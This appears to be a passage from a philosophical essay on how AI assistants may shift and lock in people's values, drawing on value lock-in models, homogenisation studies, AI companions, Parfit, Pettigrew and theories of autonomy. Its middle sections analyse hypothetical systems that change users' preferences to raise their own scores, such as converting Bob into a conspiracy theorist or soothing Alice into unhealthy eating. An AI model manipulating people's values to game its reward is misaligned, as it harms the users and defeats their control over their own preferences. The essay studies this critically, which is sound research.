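Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, include experience of this kind in a model of values. The three researchers work at Google DeepMind. In their model, each person has an assistant that keeps an estimate of its user's values, based on the past. Conditions in society keep changing, and so do the values that would serve people best. At each step, experience moves a person's values a fraction e of the way towards what conditions favour, and the assistant pulls them a fraction a of the way towards its estimate. The estimate moves a fraction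 u of the way towards the person's current values. If conditions change at a steady pace, and leaving aside the influence of other people, the person ends up behind them by

lag = (a + u) / (u × e) steps.

With the paper's default values (0.1 for a and u, 0.05 for e), the lag is 40 steps. Without an assistant it would be 20, and with an assistant that updated its estimate five times as fast it would be 24.

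Tomašev and colleagues call this value lock-in, but a person who stays 40 steps behind is still changing. In one of their simulations, after conditions changed suddenly, people with highly influential assistants stayed badly adapted for the rest of the run, while people with less influential ones soon recovered. The equations imply that the first group would also catch up eventually if conditions then stayed the same. The model also assumes that people do better by adapting. Tomašev and colleagues accept that resistance is sometimes morally necessary, and slow adaptation would be welcome in a country that was becoming more hateful.

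### Whether people are becoming more alike

The clearest evidence that LLMs make people's work more alike comes from experiments on creative writing. Doshi and Hauser found that writers who received ideas from an LLM produced stories that were better on average but more similar to one another. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, reanalysed 293 of the stories with three programs and confirmed the increase in similarity with each. The effect seems to depend on what people use the LLM for. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports that a group's metaphors became more alike when an LLM supplied the ideas, but stayed almost as varied as before when people supplied the ideas and the LLM polished the wording.

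The similarity in people's ideas may persist after they stop using AI. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) describes a week-long experiment with 61 students and a follow-up after 30 days. Those who had used ChatGPT lost their creative advantage when they had to work without it, but their ideas remained more alike. This looks like hysteresis, though the study was small and concerned ideas for creative tasks, not values.

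Outside the laboratory, the evidence of convergence is weaker than it first appeared. Researchers often measure similarity with software that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Liu and Shu found that some of this software also gives longer texts more similar lists, whatever they are about. Liu had earlier reported that conservatives' comments on Reddit became more alike after ChatGPT's release, compared with liberals' comments. When Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, 81% of the effect remained. When they compared only comments of similar length, the effect disappeared. Text length also explained an apparent convergence among answers on technical question-and-answer sites.

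Wording seems to be converging, but that doesn't necessarily mean that ideas are. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs submitted to online contests since 2019. The programs became more alike in details such as variable names. For example, programmers often pick an arbitrary number, called a seed, to make random results repeatable, and by May 2026, 92% of the programs that set a seed used 42, a joke from a comic novel. But Burtch found no evidence that people's approaches to the problems became more alike. Similarly, Sourati and colleagues analyzed 880,000 texts and found that writing became more uniform while its core content stayed the same (cited in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, 2026).

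Burtch's explanation is that people tell the LLM what they care about and leave the rest to it, and only the parts they leave to it converge. If so, whether values converge depends on how much people delegate them to the LLM. A woman who asks for help writing a kind letter to her brother has chosen kindness herself, but if she asks how she should treat him, she leaves more of the choice to the LLM.

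An institution's standards can also shift without any of its members deciding to change them. According to Abdulhai and colleagues, LLMs generated or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews at a leading AI conference in 2026. These reviews gave less weight than human reviews to a paper's clarity and importance, and more to its reproducibility. Researchers who want to publish have reason to write to these standards, and their students may learn them as normal.

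There is little sign so far that people's moral or political views are becoming more alike. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each talked to one of six LLMs, most about policy proposals and the rest about travel. Opinions ended up slightly more spread out among those who discussed policy, by about 0.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10, but not significantly more so than among those who discussed travel.

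Rahman and colleagues also looked for convergence and found none in participants' values or in the advice they wrote, even though the chatbots had briefly shifted participants' priorities in the same direction. People's values can all shift in the same direction without becoming less varied, so a researcher who looks only for a loss of diversity could miss the change.

### What pulls the other way

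The mathematical model by Qiu and colleagues contains a single LLM, whereas real users can choose between several. Competition would help more if the LLMs differed more. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared the value-based choices of ten leading LLMs in 3,000 dilemmas and found correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair. The LLMs ranked values in much the same order as people do on average, but people varied widely in their choices. In the experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, which of the six LLMs people had talked to made little difference to their opinions.

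The LLMs may even be growing more similar. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave creative tasks to 68 LLMs that 12 providers released between 2023 and 2026. When asked for unusual uses of everyday objects, newer LLMs from different providers gave more similar answers than older ones did. The trend is uncertain, because Liu and Shu list this study among those whose results could have been distorted by changes in text length.

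*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) models writers who each settle on a mixture of their own preferred style and the LLM's. If every writer gives the LLM's style a weight of 0.8, the differences between writers shrink to a fifth of their original size. Retraining the LLM on what they write changes the style they converge towards, but not how much they differ. Personalising the LLM, so that it learns partly from its own user, could preserve more of these differences.

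Qiu and colleagues object that personalisation only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Their own condition suggests that the small ones are less likely to lock in. With one person and one assistant, λ₁λ₂ itself has to exceed 1, so at least one side must give the other's view more than its face value. An assistant built to please could do this. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) reports debates in which people's opinions barely changed while the LLM's shifted clearly towards theirs, though usually not all the way.

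Dissent can protect people who do not dissent. In the earlier example of 100 people and one LLM, with both weights at 0.11, if 18 people ignored the LLM while it kept learning from them, the product would fall just below 1 and the other 82 would also reach the truth. If both weights were 0.5, 96 people would have to ignore it. Because much of the benefit of dissent goes to others, people may dissent too little. Thejaswi and colleagues make this argument about writing style, where a writer who conforms gains clarity and fluency but does not consider the value her distinctiveness had for other people.

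### Formative years and generational replacement

In the model by Thejaswi and colleagues, each writer's preferred style never changes, so everyone would drift back to it if the LLM disappeared. Children, however, would form their preferences among people who already wrote with LLMs. Suppose that an LLM removes 20% of the differences between people in each generation, and that children start from what they find around them. After three generations, about half of the original variety would be left, and switching off the LLM would not restore the rest. (The figures are invented, and children also rebel and invent things, which creates new variety.)

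How far this applies to values depends on when people form them. According to the impressionable years hypothesis, people's outlooks are most open to influence in adolescence and early adulthood, and much more stable afterwards. One study followed women who attended Bennington College in Vermont in the 1930s. Many came from conservative families and became more liberal at college, and most were still liberal decades later. Their choice of friends and husbands seems to have helped them stay liberal, much as the accounts people follow on X may sustain attitudes there.

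The political scientist Ronald Inglehart applied a similar idea to whole societies. As Tomašev and colleagues summarise it, people who grow up with scarcity place more value on security and conformity, while those who grow up in stable conditions place more on autonomy and self-expression. In Western European surveys from 1970 onwards, people born before and after the Second World War differed greatly in these values. High inflation made all age groups more concerned with security for a time, but the gaps between them largely remained as they aged. Much of the change in these societies came from generational replacement, as older people died and younger people took their place.

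In the German study by Smallenbroek and colleagues, values kept shifting until about age 40, which counts against a strict version of the hypothesis. If the formative period lasts that long, many of today's adults are still in it, but people also have longer to revise what they learned as children.

Generational replacement makes a change slow to reverse. Suppose that chatbots shape the values of everyone who grows up with them, that adults' values never change, and that adult life runs from 20 to 80. Thirty years after the first such children turn 20, they make up half of all adults. If every later generation grows up without chatbots, the share stays at half for another 30 years, because the people who die in that time grew up before chatbots existed. The share starts to fall only after that, when nobody who grew up before chatbots is still alive.

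### Children and AI companions

*Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) cites a survey by the American organisation Common Sense Media in which about three-quarters of teenagers used AI for companionship. This figure is a poor measure of how deeply they are involved, since it may count both someone who tried a companion once and someone who talks to one every night. The paper also quotes the psychologist Mitchell Prinstein, who told a US Senate committee that children who form their first models of relationships with an algorithm designed for engagement could become deeply confused about sentience and emotion. He said the consequences for toddlers' social development were unknown.

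Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers' use of AI companions. Users described exploring their identity, rehearsing relationships and finding comfort with a companion. Identity and relationships are areas in which adolescents work out what matters to them. Others said they had become dependent on a companion or that it had taken the place of people. Users felt guilt, obligation or grief even though they knew the companion was artificial. The posts can't show how common these experiences are, because people who post about their companions are not typical users.

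*Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) reports interviews with eight parents and 13 experts in developmental psychology. Parents worried that companions would promote values that conflicted with their family's beliefs about sexuality and politics. Parents who dislike a school's values can talk to the teacher, but they may never learn what a companion has said to their child.

No study seems to have repeatedly measured children's values as they grew up with chatbots. In the nearest work, *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a new, generic chatbot to 110 people who already had AI companions. Within three weeks, the participants had come to see it much as they saw their own companions. This shows how quickly a sense of relationship can form, but not whether it affects what people care about.

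Researchers could study how AI companions affect children's values by following children from about age eight in places where companions become available, or become restricted for minors, at different times. Comparing today's teenagers with earlier ones would not isolate this effect, because phones, schools and the economy have changed as well. The study would need to last at least ten years, and by the end the children would be using very different systems from those they started with.

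An adult who regrets the influence of an LLM can remember caring about other things, and may have old letters and friends to remind her. A young woman who grew up with chatbots has no such memories. She might still come to admire her grandmother's loyalty to a village or a church and decide to live by it, but she would be adopting someone else's values rather than recovering her own, and she could learn them only if there were still people or books to teach her.

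## When the changed person approves of the change

Someone who judges a change in her values by her new values has little reason to want it undone. This can be true even when she wasn't forced to change and remembers what she used to care about. Anyone who wants to do right by her must then decide whether to go by her earlier values or her later ones.

### Ideals that fade

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and he makes her promise never to agree, even if he asks. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle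 age, having grown cynical, he asks her to revoke the document.

Someone who has received a promise can normally release the person who made it. There are exceptions, such as a smoker who has made a friend promise to withhold cigarettes and now begs for one, but addiction clouds the smoker's judgment and nothing similar affects the older Russian. Parfit suggests that the Russian's wife might still feel bound, because she made her promise to the young man and the older one cannot release her on his behalf. This relies on a view of personal identity in which what matters is how memory, character and intention connect a person at one time to the person at another. These connections can weaken by degrees, so we may divide a life into successive selves, much as historians divide England's history into periods. Parfit claims that this view makes the wife's attitude more plausible, but not that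 it proves her right.

The case is persuasive partly because most readers prefer the young man. An earlier self does not have authority over later ones just because it came first. If a young miser made his wife promise never to let him give anything away, and he later grew generous, few people would want her to hold him to it.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit distinguishes losing a desire from losing an ideal. Between the ages of seven and 24 he wanted above all to be a poet, and this desire didn't depend on his continuing to have it. He lost the desire without coming to think less of poetry. He says most of us would find it hard to believe that he now has a strong reason to write poems. Someone who loses an ideal, however, has changed his mind about what is worth caring about. Parfit argues that in this case a person's reasons come from the ideals he holds at the time. The Russian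 therefore has reason to give the land away when he is young, and reason to keep it when he is older and has lost his earlier ideals.

An AI assistant can end up in the wife's position. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), Carroll, Foote and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse if she asks for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that instruction and order fast food. Unlike the wife, the assistant may have helped to change Alice's mind. If its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries works better than urging her to eat well. Alice ends up truly satisfied, though this outcome would have horrified her when she gave the first instruction.

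### A model in which the judge changes

Carroll and colleagues model this mathematically. At each step, the world is in a state s, the person is in a condition θ, and the AI system takes an action a. θ covers everything that affects how she judges the system's actions, including her values, preferences, beliefs and moods. Her judgment is a score, R_θ(s, a). The action can change both s and θ. Standard reinforcement learning has only one scoring rule, but in this model the same action can have a different score for each condition the person might be in, so somebody has to decide which score counts.

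A situation has normative ambiguity if no course of action is best by the standards of every condition the person could reach. The paper's main example is Bob, who can be in two conditions. At each step, the system either shows him conspiracy content, which makes or keeps him a conspiracy theorist, or does nothing, which returns him to his original self.

| Action | Score from the original Bob | Score from Bob the conspiracy theorist |
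|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy content | −100 | 100 |
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |

The original Bob never wants to see the content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, but the converted Bob always wants to see it, even if he stops being one. So the situation is ambiguous.

Now suppose that the system adds up the scores as Bob gives them. The first exposure scores −100 and each later one 100, so n exposures bring 100(n − 1) − 100. Doing nothing brings 10n. Over two steps the totals are 0 and 20, and the system does better to leave him alone. Over three steps they are 100 and 30, and converting him wins. Over ten steps the difference is large:

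| Course of action over ten steps | Scores as Bob gives them | All scored by the original Bob | All scored by the converted Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always show the content | 800 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Never show it | 100 | 100 | −1,000 |

The original Bob objects to all ten exposures, but the total of 800 includes his opinion of only the first, because by the second he has become someone who likes them. Doing nothing for a single step would return him to his original self, but the system never does this because the converted Bob would score that step at −100.

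Conversion would still have overtaken doing nothing, at the 112th step, if the converted Bob had scored each exposure at 11 instead of 100. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that if an irreversible change could raise a person's average score above any average possible without it, a system that adds up the scores given at each step will get the highest total by making the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

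Someone who favors adding up the scores might reply that if Bob really dreaded becoming a conspiracy theorist, he would have scored the first exposure at −2,000. Carroll and colleagues answer that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores to match, and the two would keep giving more extreme scores forever. Adding up the scores also assumes that 100 points from one Bob are worth the same as 100 from the other, which philosophers dispute.

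Bob has probably come to believe false things, which makes him an imperfect example of a change in values. His false beliefs are a reason to side with the original Bob that does not depend on the original having come first. Carroll and colleagues include beliefs in θ because current methods of inferring people's preferences from their behaviour cannot cleanly separate preferences from beliefs. The Russian landowner is a clearer example, since he may have all his facts right and simply care less about the peasants.

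### Why starting preferences are no safer

The obvious remedy is to score everything by the preferences the person had at the start. This works for the original Bob, because showing him the content now totals −1,000. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when he first uses the system, the same rule favours keeping him one. If he lost interest, the system would draw him back in over his objections. Asking him again every so often might not help, since a Bob who has been kept a conspiracy theorist will ask for more of the same.

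Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. It is narrower than lock-in across society because it concerns one person, whose preferences a system keeps from changing while he uses it. They give the example of Charlie, who talks to a therapy chatbot. If he starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, a chatbot that serves his initial preferences will encourage those patterns, even if he would have come to question them on his own.

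The rule can also lead an assistant to change people, which it was meant to prevent. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. His assistant pushes him into it, and he finds he hates the life. He scores every further step at −10, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because the rule counts only the preferences he had before he changed.

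### Eight objectives and what goes wrong with each

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that designers might give an AI system. The first three reward or permit influencing the person, the next three tie the system to a standard that may be the wrong one, and the last two often leave the system with nothing to do.

| Objective | What the system tries to maximise | Main failure |
|---|---|---|
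| Real-time reward | Scores by the person's preferences at each step | It often pays to change the person |
| Final reward | Scores for all steps by the preferences the person ends up with | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Myopic reward | The score for the current step only | Influence that pays at once remains, and the system cannot plan |
| Initial reward | Scores for all steps by the starting preferences | The person may be held in place, or pushed into a life he hates |
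| Privileged reward | Scores by one set of preferences chosen as correct | Somebody has to know which set is correct |
| Natural shifts reward | Scores by the preferences the person would have had without the system | The system cannot help people improve on those, and may still push Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time scores, with preferences developing exactly as they would have without the system | Often only doing nothing is allowed |
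| ParetoUD | Results that every possible self finds at least as good as doing nothing, with no self able to gain further unless another loses | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Final reward is the most permissive. Even when planning only one step ahead, it favours showing Bob the content, because Bob would score that outcome at 100 after being changed by it, whereas he would score being left alone at 10 if he were left alone. Carroll and colleagues compare final reward to training LLMs on the judgments people make after reading an answer, which can reward flattery and hidden mistakes. They compare real-time reward to training recommenders for long-term engagement. Both comparisons rely on a simplified picture of how developers train these systems.

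A system with a myopic objective would not convert the original Bob, because the first exposure loses 100 points and the gains come later. But it would keep a converted Bob converted. A myopic objective also makes some kinds of influence more attractive. For example, clickbait gets a good reaction today but later leaves people disillusioned with what the system recommends, and only a system with a longer-term objective would take that into account.

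Under six of the eight objectives, the AI can leave the original Bob alone, so his case is not enough to reject them all. A second example is harder to deal with. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. After exercising, she is glad she did and wants the trainer to nudge her the next time she is tired, whatever she says then. Carroll and colleagues give this example the same scores as Bob's, so an AI optimizing ParetoUD leaves Diana on the couch, and one optimizing real-time reward gets her to exercise but also converts Bob.

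Any rule based only on the scores must treat Diana's and Bob's cases the same way. If it is right to nudge Diana and wrong to convert Bob, the reason must be something other than the scores. This limit seems to deserve more attention than the faults of any single objective, because it also applies to any cleverer formula proposed later.

One possible reply is that the model leaves out facts that matter. Perhaps Diana signed up for the trainer knowing what it would do, while nobody asked Bob. Carroll and colleagues accept that their result depends partly on an incomplete description, but they doubt that designers could get all the relevant information from people. They also acknowledge that their model has no direct way to represent what people think about how their preferences change. Some of the deadlock may therefore come from the model, since the Russian was trying to record just such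 a view about his own future wishes.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective they examine either risks unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious to be very useful. Their small examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. They also point out that people help one another acceptably without having solved this problem, and they hope that AI systems could do the same.

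### Deciding for someone with different values

People face a version of the same problem when they decide whether to have a child or move to another country. In *Big Decisions*, Ullmann-Margalit (2006) compares the standard theory of rational choice to Newton's physics, which works for middle-sized objects but not for very small or very large ones. Oxford University Press (2021) illustrates the small case with someone choosing among identical boxes of cornflakes, where the theory is little help. The theory also fails for the largest decisions, which Ullmann-Margalit calls opting. Someone who opts makes an irreversible choice knowing that it will transform her, and the path she did not take continues to trouble her. Under the theory, she should compare the options by her own values, but one of the options would replace those values.

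Ullmann-Margalit contrasts opting with drifting, in which a person arrives at a new life without facing the big decision. Drifting describes Bob much better. He only saw the next item, and nobody asked him whether he wanted to become a conspiracy theorist. Her account of opting explains why that question would have been hard to answer, but it offers little help to someone who never gets to consider it.

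The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Nudges and incomplete preferences* (2022) discusses someone who drifts into being a lawyer. He may feel alienated from a career he never settled on, or he may adapt and come to prefer it, in which case he has lost the chance to settle the preference for himself. According to the article, this second loss is arguably greater, although the contented lawyer is less likely to complain.

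The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience personally transformative if it changes a person's values. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she adds that some experiences also can't be known without having them, so a childless woman can't work out what being a parent would be like for her. Paul suggests that the woman could instead decide by asking whether she wants to discover who she would become. That is a sensible question for her to ask, but it doesn't help a company decide whether to transform her, because the company's curiosity about who she might become is no substitute for her own.

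### When someone else chooses the change

Philosophers have come closest to discussing this situation in a debate about nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that make people more likely to choose one option without removing any, such as listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea, proposed that a nudge is acceptable if the people nudged would afterwards judge themselves better off. Paul and Sunstein later pointed out that this test fails when the nudge changes the values by which people judge.

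*Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) describes a man who prefers to stay childless. The government nudges him into adopting, and he comes to love the child and is glad that it did, but his later approval doesn't justify the nudge. Even when people choose for themselves, the fact that they will be glad later is not always a good reason for the choice. In a case that Pettigrew adapts from Elizabeth Harman, Deborah has a virus that would give any child she conceived now a very high chance of an aggressive cancer at around 40. The risk will be gone in three months. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and would not exchange it for the healthier one she could have had, but that hardly justifies conceiving now.

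Pettigrew shows that requiring people to approve of a change both before and after it isn't enough either. Suppose a woman values life as a parent at 128 and life without children at 120. If she adopts a child, she will come to value life as a parent at only 12 and life without children at 8. She would approve of a nudge to adopt both before and after, yet it would lead her into a life that she barely values.

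Pettigrew's own solution treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, on whose behalf the present self decides. She must normally give each of them some weight, unless she finds a self's values morally abhorrent, but she may give herself more. Pettigrew supposes that the present self has a weight of three-quarters and the future self a quarter:

| Case | Parenthood as valued now | Parenthood as valued by the future parent | Weighted value of parenthood | Value of staying childless |
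|---|---|---|---|---|
| The man who comes to love it | 8 | 128 | 38 | 12 |
| The woman who comes to dislike it | 128 | 12 | 99 | 120 |

On this account, a nudge is legitimate if the weighted values favour it both before and after the nudge. The man's nudge is therefore legitimate, even though he would rather stay childless, and the woman's is not.

Parfit's work contains an objection to giving every self a say. He argues that when we ask which ideals are worth having, the ideals held within one life have no special claim. If I should give equal weight to the ideals I will hold at 60 because they might be right, I should give the same weight to the ideals of any thoughtful stranger. Pettigrew avoids part of this objection by allowing unequal weights, and he can reply that the present self is choosing for her later selves, not for strangers. That reply is stronger for a decision about how she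 will live than for the Russian's decision about who should own the land.

Bob's conversion fails the test under Pettigrew's weights. Over the ten steps, the original Bob values the converted life at −1,000 and the converted Bob values it at 1,000. Before the conversion, the weighted value of converting him is −500, compared with 100 for leaving him alone. The conversion would pass if someone asked only the converted Bob, because he would put most of the weight on himself.

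But the protection depends on how much the changed person comes to value the new life. If the man in the first row came to value parenthood at 20 instead of 128, its weighted value would be 11 and the nudge would fail the test. Bob's conversion would pass if the converted Bob valued his new life above 3,400. Someone weighing up her own future has to predict how strong her later feelings will be. A party that can influence those feelings could make a change pass the test by making the conversion more thorough. Bob could refuse to give any weight to a self whose values he found abhorrent, but only if he foresaw becoming that self.

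People often have not decided how much weight to give their future selves. Pettigrew argues that this doesn't entitle a government to nudge them towards ends of its own choosing. He bases his objection on the power involved rather than on autonomy, because on some accounts of autonomy it is enough that people endorse their ends on reflection, as the happy parent does. He compares such nudges to party propaganda in schools, and suggests that the objection may apply to any actor with very significant power over people's lives. That could well include a company whose chatbot millions of people consult about their families and careers.

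He would allow a nudge where there is strong evidence that the person, if she thought about it, would set her weights in a way that favours it, both before and after the nudge. This evidence would mostly be statistics on what similar people have chosen. AI companies have a great deal of this information, but much of it comes from people who were already using their systems. If those systems had changed what their users wanted, the records would still show that the users were satisfied.

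## Autonomy and whose values they are

A person's approval of a change in her values, whether before or after it happens, is a poor guide to whether the change was acceptable. Another approach is to ask whether the new values are her own. Philosophers call people autonomous if they govern their lives by values that are their own rather than imposed by others. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains, respect for autonomy is a central reason not to override people's wishes in order to benefit them. If a woman's values are her own, her friends can argue with her, but they should normally leave the decision to her.

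Every value has outside causes, so having them can't by itself disqualify a value as a person's own. Christman (1991) observes in *Autonomy and Personal History* that nobody is self-made. A theory of autonomy therefore has to distinguish causes that leave a value the person's own from causes that don't.

An invented case makes the theories easier to compare. Irene is a hospital pharmacist with a husband, two children and a mother who lives nearby. Every evening for two years, she asks an AI assistant for advice on decisions such as whether to take on a project or skip Sunday lunch at her mother's. The assistant never lies to her or tells her what to value, but it mentions her prospects at work more often than her family. By the end, she has a senior post and sees much less of her family. She also cares more about her career and less about her family. She has thought about this change in her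 values and approves of it. Nobody at the company that makes the assistant intended the change.

### Endorsement and where it comes from

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) builds on the fact that people have desires about their own desires. Wanting a cigarette is a first-order desire, and wanting to have that desire, or to be rid of it, is a second-order desire. When someone wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition.

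Frankfurt describes three drug addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict hates his craving and always loses his fight against it. Because he sides with his desire to stop, he can say that the force moving him is not his own. The wanton addict follows whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which one wins. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive his craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt holds that the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, although he could not have stopped, because he has made the craving his own by endorsing it.

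Critics ask what makes the endorsement itself the person's own. If a third-order desire must endorse it, then a fourth-order desire must endorse that one, and so on without end. Frankfurt replies that a decisive commitment ends the series. If a man wants without reservation to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work, he has no further question to settle about whether he wants to want this.

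This reply stops the regress but doesn't explain where the commitment came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that manipulation and oppression can affect people's reflective judgments as much as their ordinary desires. The assistant may have given Irene both her ambition and her approval of it. In a footnote, Frankfurt considers a willing addict whose addiction someone else deliberately caused. He thinks the addict and the other person may both be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug, just as two people who flick separate switches for the same light at the same moment are each fully responsible for the light going on. But this answer concerns responsibility, and even if Irene is fully responsible for missing her daughter's concert, we can still ask whether the ambition that kept her at work is hers.

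Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, also requires people to identify with their motives, but he adds a requirement about how they come to do so, which he calls procedural independence. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, it excludes psychological disturbance, manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning. Someone who adopts a faith after months of reading and argument can meet the requirement, but not someone who adopts it because his captors let him sleep only when he prayed. The requirement doesn't limit what a person values, and Dworkin accepts that an autonomous person could choose to live at another's command.

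"Unacceptable" is difficult to define here. Every upbringing is social conditioning, and defining the unacceptable kinds as those that undermine autonomy would be circular. Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), proposes to separate influences that improve people's ability to reflect from those that subvert it. That settles the case of the captors but not Irene's. Each evening the assistant may have given her more to think about than she would have come up with alone, but its selection was lopsided. Vice's *Personal Autonomy* (1999) argues that some people satisfy both of Dworkin's conditions and still lack autonomy. Dworkin could answer some such examples by saying that the critic merely dislikes what the person values, but that answer fails if the problem is how the person came to value it.

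### Learning where a value came from

Christman looks at the person's whole history with a value. In his 1991 version, a desire is autonomous if the person did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had. Her reflection must be minimally rational, free of self-deception, and not inhibited by anything. *Defending Historical Autonomy* (Christman, 1993) extended the test from desires to values and character traits.

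*Autonomous by default* (Quante 2012) quotes the fuller version from Christman's 2009 book *The Politics of Persons*. On this version, if a person reflected at length, in a variety of conditions, on how she came to hold a value, and would then feel and judge that it had no place in any acceptable story of her life, she is alienated from it and not autonomous with respect to it. Otherwise the value is her own, provided that nothing distorts her reflection and she can act on the value and think critically about it. The reflection is hypothetical, so she need not actually do it.

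A surgeon might learn that she chose medicine because her mother praised her whenever she bandaged a doll. This probably wouldn't trouble her. If she learned that her parents had persuaded her school to mark down her paintings, she might see her love of surgery as something others had arranged. Her present enthusiasm is the same in both cases, and on Frankfurt's account the cases would be alike as long as she didn't find out.

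Christman requires only the absence of alienation because he thinks requiring wholehearted endorsement is too demanding. Most people have traits they would not applaud and live with some inner conflict. Quante objects that this leaves unclear how much alienation it takes to fail the test. If people fail only when they are too alienated to present a minimally settled sense of themselves to others, almost any value held by a functioning adult will pass. If milder unease is enough to fail, the test is about as demanding as requiring wholehearted endorsement. Quante would instead presume that people are autonomous until there is a specific reason to doubt it.

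Irene's case raises a harder problem, because she would judge the story of her life by standards that the assistant may have changed. If someone told her its advice had been lopsided, she might say she had been lucky. Christman can answer that her reflection is distorted and so does not count. But applying that condition requires knowing how Irene would reflect without the distortion, which is much of what the test was supposed to find out.

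The test still has a practical use. Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, concludes from it that observing users' behaviour is not enough to show whether an AI system manipulates them, and that researchers must also let users reflect critically and see whether they endorse their decisions. Irene could review the record of her conversations, with counts of how often the assistant had mentioned her work and her family. If this left her untroubled, it would be better evidence that the values were hers than her general contentment, though it would not prove it.

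*Autonomy, Self-appraisal, and the Motive of Care* presents the difficulty as a dilemma for every theory that relies on reflection. A theory that requires little reflection faces fatal counterexamples, while one that requires a lot excludes many people whom we regard as autonomous. The paper proposes judging autonomy instead by whether people's actions flow from their substantive commitments. This covers people who seldom examine their lives, but it is less help with Irene, because her commitments themselves changed.

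### Values installed overnight

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele designed a case to show that a person's present state of mind is not enough to determine whether her values are her own. Ann, a philosopher, has come to value hard work above almost everything else. Her colleague Beth is just as talented but has other interests. The dean wants Beth to publish more, so he has brainwashers give her Ann's values without her knowledge. Beth wakes up valuing hard work as Ann does and, on reflection, endorses her new values wholeheartedly. A theory based only on their present psychology must treat the two women alike, but Mele thinks that Ann's values are her own and Beth's are not.

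His explanation is that the brainwashers bypassed Beth's capacities for controlling her own mental life. On his account, a person does not hold a value autonomously if it was produced by bypassing those capacities, she did not arrange the bypassing, none of her values support it except other implanted ones, and she is practically unable to shed it. Ann may be just as unable to stop valuing hard work, but she developed that value herself.

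A defender of Frankfurt can reply that although the dean did Beth a terrible wrong, her new values are now hers, because she has no others. But the wrong does not fully explain our reaction. If a lightning strike had produced exactly the same change, nobody would have wronged Beth, yet her sudden devotion to work would still not seem to be her own.

That reaction may weaken with time. If Beth lives by her new values for ten years, makes friends through them and keeps them even when doing so requires sacrifice, it becomes odd to insist that they belong to someone else. A theory based only on where values come from cannot explain why. Mele's condition about shedding partly explains it, because ten years of living by a value mean more if she could have given it up.

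Irene changed more slowly than Beth, over some 700 evenings, but what matters to Mele is whether a change bypasses a person's capacities for judgment, not how fast it happens. Irene read the advice, weighed it and sometimes rejected it, so she used those capacities throughout. But she could not weigh considerations that never came up. If the assistant's omissions did most to change her, part of the process bypassed her judgment.

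### The part other people play

The accounts so far make autonomy depend on the individual's mind and its history. The feminist philosophers in *Relational Autonomy* (2000), a collection edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, start from the fact that people form their identities in relationships. Baumann's *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes causal accounts, in which relationships help people develop and exercise autonomy, from constitutive accounts, in which a person's social environment or standing is part of what autonomy is.

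Hardly anyone would deny that relationships affect autonomy, but constitutive accounts make the more controversial claim that relationships are part of what autonomy is. Suppose two women have the same thoughts, values and upbringing, but one has a husband who could overrule any of her decisions. On a constitutive account, she can count as less autonomous even if he never does so. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, count both respect from others and self-respect as parts of autonomy. Someone whom others treat as incapable of running her own life may come to believe that she is. On this view, if Irene no longer trusts herself to decide anything without the assistant, her autonomy has suffered, whatever she thinks of her career. The other theories hardly consider this kind of loss.

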